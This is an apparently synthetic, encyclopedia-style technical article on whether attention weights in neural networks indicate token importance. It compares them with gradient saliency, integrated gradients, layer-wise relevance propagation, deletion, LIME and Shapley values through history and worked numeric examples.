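# Attention as token importance: how attention weights compare with feature importance, saliency maps and feature attribution

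## What attention weights are, and how they came to be read as importance (2014–2018)

Attention weights are numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text, images or other data, to set how much each part of the input counts when it combines the parts into one result. Most large language models are transformers, which compute thousands of these weights for a single sentence. The weights are easy to extract and draw, and since the mid-2010s people have used them to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

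People who use attention as an explanation usually show a sentence with each word shaded by its attention weight, darker for higher, and present the dark words as the ones important to the model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives a typical example, a complaint about a film with the phrase "what a waste of time" near the end, which a classifier rated 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The heatmap highlights "waste", and most people who see it will conclude that this word is largely responsible for the low rating. The claim at issue is that a high weight on a word shows the word is responsible for the output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining what machine-learning models do, already had other ways to measure how much a word matters, and in 2019 they began to check attention against them.

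### From tokens to a weighted sum

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers, often several hundred long) whose entries are tuned during training. Every later step is arithmetic on such vectors.

The film-review classifier has a single attention layer. A recurrent network below that layer processes the embeddings in order and updates a running summary, the hidden state, at every token. Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional network, with one pass from left to right and one from right to left, so the hidden state at each position depends on the words on both sides. A 50-token review produces 50 hidden states, but the classifier needs a single vector to compute its rating.

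Attention supplies that vector by taking a weighted average. A scoring function compares each hidden state with another vector, the query, which stands for what the model needs at that point; in a question-answering model, for example, the query comes from the question. The result is one score per position. The softmax function then converts the scores s₁ … sₙ into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

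Exponentials are always positive, so every weight is positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. In the general notation, which Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, apply to the whole family of designs, the vector that the scoring function compares with the query is the key, kᵢ, and the vector that enters the average is the value, vᵢ. The output of the layer is

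y = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

In the recurrent classifier, the hidden state is both key and value. A final layer multiplies y by learned coefficients and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

A token can have the largest attention weight and still contribute little to the output, because its contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also, for simplicity, that their values are the single numbers 0.1, −2 and 1. Multiplying each weight by its value gives 0.07, −0.49 and 0.09, which add up to an output of −0.33. A heatmap of the weights would shade the first token darkest, but the second token contributes most to the output and makes it negative. The heatmap can't show that negative effect because attention weights are never negative.

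An attention weight in this classifier applies to the hidden state at a word's position rather than strictly to the word, because the recurrent network has already mixed information from neighbouring words into that state.

### The same mechanism in a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network and built a translation model, the transformer, in which attention alone moves information between positions. Each token's vector passes through three learned matrices that produce a query, a key and a value, so every position has a query of its own. The score between position i and position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. With the vectors for all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step reads

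Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The division helps with training. Long vectors tend to produce large dot products, which push the softmax into a region where its gradients, which the network learns from, almost vanish.

Each attention head now has n × n weights for a sentence of n tokens, where the classifier had n. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, then joined their outputs and multiplied the result by another matrix. A residual connection adds the attention step's input to its output, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the result. The 2017 model had six such layers in its encoder, which processes the source sentence, and six in its decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time and blocks attention to later positions.

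For a 20-token sentence, the recurrent classifier computes 20 attention weights, while the encoder of the 2017 transformer computes 19,200 (6 layers × 8 heads × 20 query positions × 20 key positions). Shading each word by a single value therefore requires choosing a layer, a head and a query position, or averaging over them, and the explanation depends partly on that choice.

### How the weights became explanations

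Attention weights have been read as importance since the mechanism was introduced. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) addressed a weakness of existing neural translation systems, which compressed every source sentence into one fixed-size vector and did worse on longer sentences. They kept one vector per source word, called an annotation, and had the model compute a new weighted sum of the annotations for each word of the translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the score on an English-to-French test from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

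Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as grids, with the English words along one side, the French words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. Most of the bright cells lay on the diagonal, since the two languages largely keep the same order. They left the diagonal where the order differs. For "European Economic Area", the French "zone" aligned with "Area", and the next French words aligned with "Economic" and then "European". For the article in "l'homme", the weights covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the next word. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that such grids show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word".

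Translation suited this reading because a bilingual reader knows which words correspond and can check the row of weights for each output word against that knowledge. However, the evidence consisted of four sample sentences whose alignments looked right. Bahdanau and colleagues also worded their claim more narrowly than later users interpreted it. They attached importance to the annotation rather than to the word itself, and they described an annotation as holding information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the surroundings of one word.

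*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) introduced a model that writes captions for photographs. An image-recognition network turns the photograph into 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid, and the model computes a weight for each cell before writing each word. The paper interprets this weight in two ways. In the variant that picks one cell at random, it is the probability that the cell is the right place to focus. In the variant that averages all the cells, it is the cell's relative importance "in blending" the vectors. To display the weights, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid sixteenfold, smoothed it and laid it over the photograph, where it forms a white glow around, for example, a frisbee. They wrote that this added an "extra layer of interpretability" and used it to investigate mistakes, such as a wrong caption about a woman holding a clock.

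Two details of the design complicate that use. The image regions behind neighbouring cells overlap heavily, so the highlighted areas in a heatmap are less precise than they look. And when Xu and colleagues trained the averaging variant, they added a penalty that pushed each cell's total weight over the whole caption towards 1, so that no part of the image went without attention. The penalty improved the captions, but it also produces some of the pattern in a heatmap, regardless of what the picture shows.

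Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, used attention to predict heart failure from patients' records of past visits, drawing on a health-system dataset of some 14 million visits by 263,683 people. A doctor would want to know which visit and which diagnosis led to a warning. Choi and colleagues saw that ordinary attention would not show this, because the recurrent network mixes the visits before the weights are applied. *RETAIN* instead represents each visit as the sum of the vectors for the medical codes recorded in it, and uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights, so each weight applies to a single visit. This change barely affected accuracy. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops the disease above a random one who does not, was 0.8705, against 0.8706 for a plain recurrent network.

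They still did not take the weight as the explanation. On its own, they wrote, it reveals which visit influenced the prediction "but not why". For the contribution of medical code k in visit j they used a longer product:

ω = αⱼ · W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) · xⱼₖ

Here αⱼ is the visit's attention weight, βⱼ is a second set of weights with one entry per coordinate of the embedding, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, eₖ is the code's embedding, W is the output layer, and the input value xⱼₖ is 1 if the code appears in the visit and 0 if it does not. Unlike an attention weight, ω can be negative. In one patient's record, old skin complaints contributed little and recent heart diagnoses contributed a great deal. When Choi and colleagues added two medications for irregular heartbeat, these made negative contributions and the predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. A softmax weight could have shown that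 the visit was influential, but not that something in it lowered the risk. The formula treats αⱼ and βⱼ as fixed although both depend on the visits, but it still described the model's computation much more closely than a heatmap of α would have.

Most users were less careful. A sentence from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) came to represent the general view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The original goes on to limit this claim to tasks that model an alignment between input and output, such as machine translation and summarization. The paper is also an odd source for an endorsement of attention, because it proposed a rival measure of importance, in which one erases a word and records how much the model's output changes. Li and colleagues recommended erasure partly because it also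 works for tasks that attention does not suit.

The limit they set is sensible, because a sentiment classifier produces one rating for a whole review, with no word-by-word correspondence to check its weights against. Yet claims of interpretability became common for tasks of this kind. Jain and Wallace, who quoted the sentence from Li and colleagues without its second half, listed six papers from 2015 to 2018 that presented attention as a source of interpretability. They admitted that one of them had done the same. They also had the impression that translation researchers seldom stressed interpretability.

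"Attention Is All You Need" (2017), which introduced the transformer, mentioned as a "side benefit" that self-attention, in which the positions of a single sequence attend to one another, might yield more interpretable models. Its appendix gives examples. In the fifth of the six encoder layers, several heads link the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. Two other heads have sharply concentrated weights for the word "its", apparently to connect the pronoun with what it refers to. These examples show how individual heads relate the words of a sentence, not which words determined the model's output, although pictures of the two look much the same.

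### The wording since then

People first defined attention as a measure of importance when writing about older models, and they still define it that way. In their survey, Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes attention as a mechanism that "indicates the importance of a particular word or part of a word", and IBM's *What is self-attention?* says that models use the mechanism to weigh the importance of tokens. Encyclopedias use similar phrases.

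This is a defensible account of one layer, where a larger weight makes a given value vector count for more in the layer's sum. The survey's wording is more careful because it refers to feature vectors, while the glossary refers to words. A reader who takes the glossary literally assumes, without noticing, that the vector stands for the word at the same position and that its weight in one layer's sum shows how much the word matters to the network's final answer.

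Some recent work still reads attention weights as importance while acknowledging the objections. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case and offers its attention weights over the sentences of the case as a useful explanation. The paper cites the 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions, claims only "partial transparency", and tests whether removing the most heavily weighted sentences changes the prediction. This test matters more than the weights themselves because it measures importance without relying on attention.

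### What explainable AI means by importance

Feature importance is a score for how much a model relies on an input feature, such as a word, a pixel or a laboratory value. It can be local, for one prediction, or global, for a whole dataset. The word "waste" could decide the prediction for a single review but hardly matter globally if few reviews contain it. A feature attribution method works on one prediction and gives each feature a score, usually with a plus or minus sign, for its share in the output. A saliency map is a picture of these scores laid over the input. The term was used earlier in computer models of human and animal vision, where a saliency map marked the parts of an image that stand out, computed from hand-designed image features. In explainable AI, it often refers specifically to the size of the output's gradient at each feature, which measures how sensitive the output is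 to a slight change in that feature.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. The heatmap that highlights "waste" is highly plausible, because almost anyone asked to pick the telling word in that review would choose it. How faithful the heatmap is depends on the classifier's computations, which the reader cannot see.

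The early heatmap papers offered evidence that attention weights were plausible. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments "agree well with our intuition", and Xu and colleagues reported much the same of theirs. This agreement is some evidence that training had gone well, since a translation model whose weights fell on unrelated words would be suspect. But a model may solve the task in an unexpected way. Intuition about the task is then a poor guide to how the model works, and these are the cases in which people most want an explanation.

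### Three meanings of "attention"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "attention", which in psychology means the capacity of people and animals to select some of what they perceive. The mechanism's designers borrowed the word deliberately. Xu and colleagues introduced their captioning model by referring to the human visual system and described it as learning to "fix its gaze" on objects, while Choi and colleagues processed each patient's visits in reverse order to imitate a physician. The comparison helped in designing networks, but it isn't evidence about what the weights mean, because a person who attends to one word at least partly ignores the others, whereas a softmax gives every position it covers a weight above zero.

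In machine learning, attention is the computation described above, and an attention weight is a number that anyone with access to the network can extract and check. Many writers also use "attention" loosely to mean the importance of tokens in the prompt to the model, however that importance is measured.

*VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "attention" so loosely that its "attention visualization" method for large language models involves no attention weights. The method looks up each token of a prompt in GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors, here with 50 numbers each, and adds the vectors together. It then subtracts the tokens one at a time and measures how much the sum changes in direction and in length. For each token, it also computes a third score from the 50 dimensions separately, then multiplies the three results. In the example prompt "The AI system processes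 natural language effectively", "AI" scores highest, at 10.60, and "The" lowest, at 0.0018.

Removing tokens is an established way to measure importance, and *VISTA* cites Li and colleagues for it. Li and colleagues erased words from the input of the model they wanted to understand and recorded what that model did, whereas none of the steps described in *VISTA* runs a language model. *VISTA* lists among its limitations that GloVe vectors ignore context and that the method does not model interactions between tokens. In its basic form, the method also ignores word order, because a sum is the same in any order, and gives a prompt the same scores whichever language model receives it.

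## How saliency and feature attribution methods score a token (2013–2017)

Between 2013 and 2017, while attention heatmaps were becoming popular, researchers in explainable AI published methods for scoring the parts of an input. Unlike *VISTA*, these methods run the model they explain. The user picks one input and one output, such as a classifier's score for "positive", and the method computes a number for each part of the input. Most were first used on images and then on text within a few years. In the formulas below, x₁ … xₙ are the embeddings of the n tokens, x is all of them together, and f(x) is the model's score for the chosen output.

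### The gradient and its size

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the simplest kind of image classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's coefficient shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed coefficients for pixels, but close to one particular image it behaves roughly like a linear classifier:

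f(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at that image

The vector w is the gradient. Each entry is a slope, the change in the score per unit of change in one pixel. Simonyan and colleagues drew the absolute values of these slopes as an image, so a bright spot marks a pixel where a slight change would move the score a lot, up or down. A colour pixel has three slopes, and they used the largest absolute value.

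The map requires the same two passes used in training a network: a forward pass to compute the score and a backward pass to compute all the slopes at once. The maps also contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues combined them with colour-based segmentation in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner had an error rate of 29.9%, but had trained on the objects' locations, whereas their network was trained only on a label for each whole image.

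For text, the gradient at one token is a vector with one entry for each dimension of the embedding. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) plotted all 60 entries for every word, using recurrent networks that rated the sentiment of sentences. For "I hate the movie", all three of their networks had large gradients at "hate" and small ones at the other words.

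A longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", exposed a weakness in the saliency map. The simplest of the networks correctly rated the sentence very negative, yet its steep slopes were in the clause about the plot, with almost none in "I hate the movie". When the researchers gave it the clause about the plot alone, it rated the clause positive with high confidence. The negative rating must therefore have come from the words that the saliency map scored near zero. Li, Chen and colleagues suggested that a slope is too rough an approximation for a highly non-linear network. Two of them, Jiwei Li and Dan Jurafsky, went further in their 2016 paper on erasure, which described the linearity behind this score as an "overly strong assumption".

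### One score per token

A heatmap of words needs one number per word, but the gradient has one slope for each dimension of the word's embedding, so the slopes have to be combined. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) calls the rule for combining them a composition scheme. Suppose a word has the two-dimensional embedding (0.5, 1) and the gradient there is (3, −4). The mean of the slopes is −0.5. The sum of their absolute values, the L1 norm, is 7, and the length of the gradient vector, the L2 norm, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The dot product of the gradient with the embedding is 3 × 0.5 − 4 × 1 = −2.5. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, list all four as current practice and note that they can contradict one another. Some researchers also use the absolute value of the dot product, a version that appears in the review *Interpreting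 Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021).

The two norms are never negative, so they can't show whether a word pushed the score up or down. The mean has a sign, but the sign says little, because it comes from adding slopes along directions of the embedding space that have no common meaning. The dot product is easier to justify. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived it by asking for the slope with respect to the word itself. When a network looks up a word's embedding, it in effect multiplies a table of embeddings by a vector that has a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to that 1 is

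∇ᵢf · xᵢ

where ∇ᵢf is the gradient at token i. The usual name for this score is gradient×input. It estimates, on the assumption that the slope stays constant, what the model gains from having the word's entry at 1 rather than 0. It costs no more than the gradient.

Denil and colleagues ranked whole sentences in the same way and tested the ranking on film reviews. A separate classifier labelled 83.04% of full reviews correctly. Given only the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences, it reached 82.84%, against 73.20% for a random fifth. The scores therefore identified sentences that express the reviewer's opinion. The test is weaker evidence that the scores are faithful to the network being explained, because a different classifier labelled the extracts.

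### Sensitivity and contribution

Multiplying by the input changes what a score measures. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better invested in x₂. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the predicted capital is $115,000, of which x₁ supplies $105,000 despite its smaller slope and x₂ supplies only $10,000.

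The slope measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly. The dollar amount is the feature's contribution, meaning how much of the actual output is due to the feature's actual value compared with a baseline, here investing nothing. A gradient norm measures sensitivity, while gradient×input estimates a contribution.

The same difference appears in trained networks. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes a regression in which several variables had linear effects. The plain gradient scored each one close to one throughout, so it measured how steeply the prediction depended on a variable but not how much the variable added to a particular prediction.

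Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, measured how often sensitivity and contribution scores disagree on text. In their example of a car photograph, sensitivity concerns "what makes this car image more or less a car", and contribution concerns "what makes this image a car at all". They scored the words of 1,165 newsgroup posts by squared gradients, which measure sensitivity, and by layer-wise relevance propagation, a contribution method described below. The two methods picked the same top word in 81.9% of the posts, but agreed on the top two words in 42.6%, the top three in 15.8% and the top four in 4.0%. The darkest word in a heatmap is therefore usually the same under both methods, but the rest of the heatmap depends heavily on which quantity the method measures.

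The terms vary from paper to paper. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" and contributions "global", although both concern a single prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, use "saliency" for contributions, although the original saliency maps showed sensitivities. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the "local" and "global" labels and recommends comparing the two kinds of score separately. So a low correlation between attention and another measure could simply mean that they measure different quantities.

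### Integrated gradients

A slope can be zero at a feature that decided the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient and gradient×input both give x a score of 0, even though x raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. A classifier that is already nearly certain of its answer can also saturate, because one more piece of evidence barely changes its score.

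Integrated gradients avoids the problem by looking at slopes along a whole path. The user chooses a baseline input x′ that is supposed to carry no information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradients on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

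The token scores always add up to exactly f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If a classifier's score is 0.9 for a review and 0.1 for the baseline, the token scores sum to 0.8. A token with a score of 0.4 therefore accounts for half of the difference, whereas a gradient norm of 0.4 has no comparable meaning. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

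The integral makes the method slower because Sundararajan and colleagues approximated it with a sum over points on the path, each of which needs its own gradient. They found that 20 to 300 points brought the total to within 5% of the correct value, but a highly non-linear translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

Choosing a baseline is harder for text than for images. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings. They acknowledged that these correspond to no valid text, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector represents a completely unimportant word. Bastings and Filippova mention another option, the embedding of a mask token repeated at every position. Contributions are measured relative to the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the scores. The points along the path are blends of embeddings that generally match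 no real word.

Even so, the results were useful. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they seek, "how many" received high scores for numeric answers, as it should, but the name "charles" turned out to trigger yes/no answers. In the translation system, the scores for the German "morgen" fell mostly on "morning" and those for "und" on "and". Bahdanau and colleagues had drawn similar word alignments from attention weights, but Sundararajan and colleagues obtained theirs from gradients of the output.

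### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing up the output score itself, working backwards through the network. The method, usually shortened to LRP, starts with the output score as the total "relevance" and passes it down one layer at a time. Each neuron k shares its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its value:

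Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ′ zⱼ′ₖ) Rₖ, with zⱼₖ = xⱼwⱼₖ

Here xⱼ is the output of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the strength of its connection to neuron k. If neuron k has a relevance of 6 and a value of 3, to which two neurons contributed 4 and −1, those neurons receive relevances of 8 and −2, which sum to 6. A small constant ε in the denominator keeps the shares from becoming very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

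Arras and colleagues extended LRP to text, using a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. LRP assigned a relevance value to each of the 300 entries of a word's embedding, and they added these values to get a signed score for the word. Adding them makes sense because, unlike slopes, they are shares of one total. The network also had a max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across the text, and LRP gave all of that feature's relevance to the position where the largest value occurred.

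LRP needs one forward pass and one special backward pass, but someone has to write a rule for each kind of layer, and those rules are partly a matter of choice. Arras and colleagues spread each neuron's bias, a constant added to its inputs, evenly over those inputs so that the total stayed the same. Layers that multiply two computed quantities need further rules. Attention is one, because it multiplies a weight by a value and both depend on the input.

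Ancona and colleagues showed that the ε version of LRP is the same as gradient×input in a network whose only non-linear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ε version failed to produce meaningful scores with some other non-linear functions, such as the sigmoid. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP scores. They argued that attributions should depend only on what a network computes, not on how it is built. Their argument is persuasive if the aim is to explain how the output relates to the input, but less so if the aim is to explain how a particular network arrived at its answer.

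### Deletion

The most direct way to find out whether a word matters is to remove it and run the model again:

Dᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of photographs and recorded the effect on a classifier's output. Li and colleagues did the same with words in 2016. They defined a word's importance as the relative increase in −log P when the word is missing, averaged over the test sentences that contain it. P is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so −log P is near zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is wrong. For one of their recurrent networks, "masterpiece" had an importance of 104.

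A word's importance can also be negative, which means the network does better without it. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence labeled negative, "revelatory" scored −0.90, so erasing it removed 90% of the −log P. Li and colleagues used such cases to find what confused their networks, including positive words in ironic or hypothetical sentences.

A text of n tokens requires n + 1 forward passes, one for the original and one for each deletion. No slopes are involved, so saturation in the narrow sense doesn't arise, but deletion has several problems of its own:

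- There are different ways to remove a word. A researcher can set its embedding to zero, replace it with a placeholder or leave it out and close the gap, and the model may respond differently to each.
- Text with a hole in it may be unlike anything the model saw in training. As Bastings and Filippova point out, the score may then drop because the input is strange, not because an important word is missing.
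- Deleting one word at a time misses redundancy. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", removing either one may change little because the other remains.

Ancona and colleagues saw the effect of redundancy in a network that recognised handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels by importance, once using deletion and once using integrated gradients, then removed them in each order. The deletion ranking changed the network's score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They concluded that deletion better describes what each feature does alone, while integrated gradients better captures the effect of many features together.

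### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removed many words at once, at random, and fitted a simple model to the results. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), produces thousands of variants of a text, each with a different set of words missing, and records the classifier's output for each one. It then looks for the linear model

g(z) = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢzᵢ

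that best matches those outputs, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present in the variant and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over the variants. The factor π(z) is larger for variants closer to the original text, so that these count for more. The coefficient βᵢ is the word's score. To keep the explanation readable, Ribeiro and colleagues also limited the number of words with non-zero coefficients. In its usual form for text, LIME removes every occurrence of a word together, so it scores distinct words rather than positions.

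LIME doesn't need access to a model's internals, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, and its accuracy did not reveal this.

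The method has to run the model many times, which can be slow. With 5,000 variants, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, but explaining one by a large image network took about 10 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the original input, although users can detect this from the quality of the fit. Repeating the procedure with new random variants can give different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

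### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their scores from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty input one at a time and noting how much each one changes the output. The change depends on which tokens are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

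φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of tokens that exclude i, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and f(S) is the output when only those tokens are present. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the tokens in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

One of Lundberg and Lee's examples shows how Shapley values differ from deletion. A formula gives a patient a sickness score of 5 for fever alone or cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. For a patient with both, deletion gives each symptom 2 − 5 = −3, which makes both look like signs of health. In the Shapley calculation, a symptom adds 5 if it is added first and −3 if it is added second, for an average of 1. The two symptoms' values sum to the patient's score of 2.

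Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- The scores and a base value together add up to the output.
- A missing feature gets a score of zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

They also asked people to divide the credit in this example and in a second one about prize money. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with other methods' scores. This is mainly evidence of plausibility, although the participants knew exactly how these tiny models worked, which no one does for a neural network.

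An exact calculation requires the output for every subset of tokens, which is 2ⁿ outputs, or more than a million for 20 tokens. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Lundberg and Lee's practical version, SHAP, approximates the values, either by sampling or by a regression like LIME's with a specific choice of weights:

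π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |z|) · |z| · (n − |z|)]

Here |z| is the number of features present and C(n, |z|) is the number of ways to choose that many.

Most models can't process an input with features missing, so SHAP defines f(S) as the average output over the possible values of the missing features, and the base value as the average output when every feature is missing. In practice, it usually treats the features as independent. Words in a sentence are not, so SHAP can produce combinations of words that no one would write. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern about mixtures of an input and a baseline.

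Sundararajan and colleagues also showed that two well-founded methods can divide credit differently. In one example, a function returns the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed. They acknowledged that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

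Ancona and colleagues studied five contribution methods, including gradient×input, integrated gradients, LRP and deletion. They proved that the scores of every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five methods give identical scores. In other models features interact, and a single number per feature can't describe every interaction, so two of these methods can disagree about a network without either being wrong.

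### One sentence, scored by each method

The tokens "not", "good" and "." are enough to compare attention with these measures. Suppose that a classifier with one attention layer gives them weights α = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Suppose also that its final layer turns their value vectors into single numbers for the positive class, u = (−4, 2, 0.1). The score for "positive" is then

y = Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ = −0.8 + 0.6 + 0.05 = −0.15

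If the weights stay fixed, the slope of y with respect to uᵢ is αᵢ. An attention weight therefore measures sensitivity, or how strongly the output responds to a change in a token's value, just as 10 was the response to an extra dollar in x₂. The full stop has the highest sensitivity but contributes almost nothing to the output.

When the attention weights are fixed, y is linear in the values, so the contribution methods all give the same scores, (−0.8, 0.6, 0.05). Gradient×input multiplies the slope αᵢ by the input uᵢ. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages the slope, which is αᵢ everywhere, and multiplies it by uᵢ. LRP divides y among the tokens in proportion to αᵢuᵢ. The Shapley value is αᵢuᵢ because each token adds the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens are added.

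A real deletion also changes the weights, because the softmax makes the remaining ones sum to 1. Without the full stop, the weights of "not" and "good" rise to 0.4 and 0.6, and y falls from −0.15 to −0.40. The deletion score of the full stop is 0.25, five times its contribution with fixed weights. Its own value is close to zero, but it held half of the total weight and so diluted the effect of the other two tokens. In general, the deletion score is

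αᵢ(uᵢ − y) / (1 − αᵢ)

The numerator is the slope of y with respect to sᵢ, the token's score before the softmax, so it is itself a sensitivity. Raising sᵢ takes weight away from the other tokens and moves y towards uᵢ. If uᵢ already equals y, a small change in the token's weight has no effect, however large the weight is.

| Measure | "not" | "good" | "." | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, αᵢ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
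| Contribution with fixed weights, αᵢuᵢ | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Slope through the softmax score, αᵢ(uᵢ − y) | −0.77 | 0.645 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Deletion, remaining weights rescaled | −0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Shapley value, remaining weights rescaled | −2.25 | 1.69 | 0.41 | −0.15 |

In the last row, the output for an empty text is set to 0. The scores add up to the same total as the fixed-weight contributions, but the individual scores are much larger, only because of a different choice about what happens to the weights when a token is missing.

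Attention ranks the full stop first and "not" last. Every other measure, ordered by magnitude, gives the reverse order. The values in this example are deliberately unequal. If all three had the same magnitude, αᵢuᵢ would rank the tokens in the same order as attention, so how well attention works as a proxy for contribution depends on how much the values vary in a trained model.

Lopardo and colleagues worked out the corresponding formula for a complete, though small, classifier with one attention layer and several heads. For each head, the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding is

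α · WᵥᵀWₗᵀ + (α / √d) · (u − y) · Wₖᵀq

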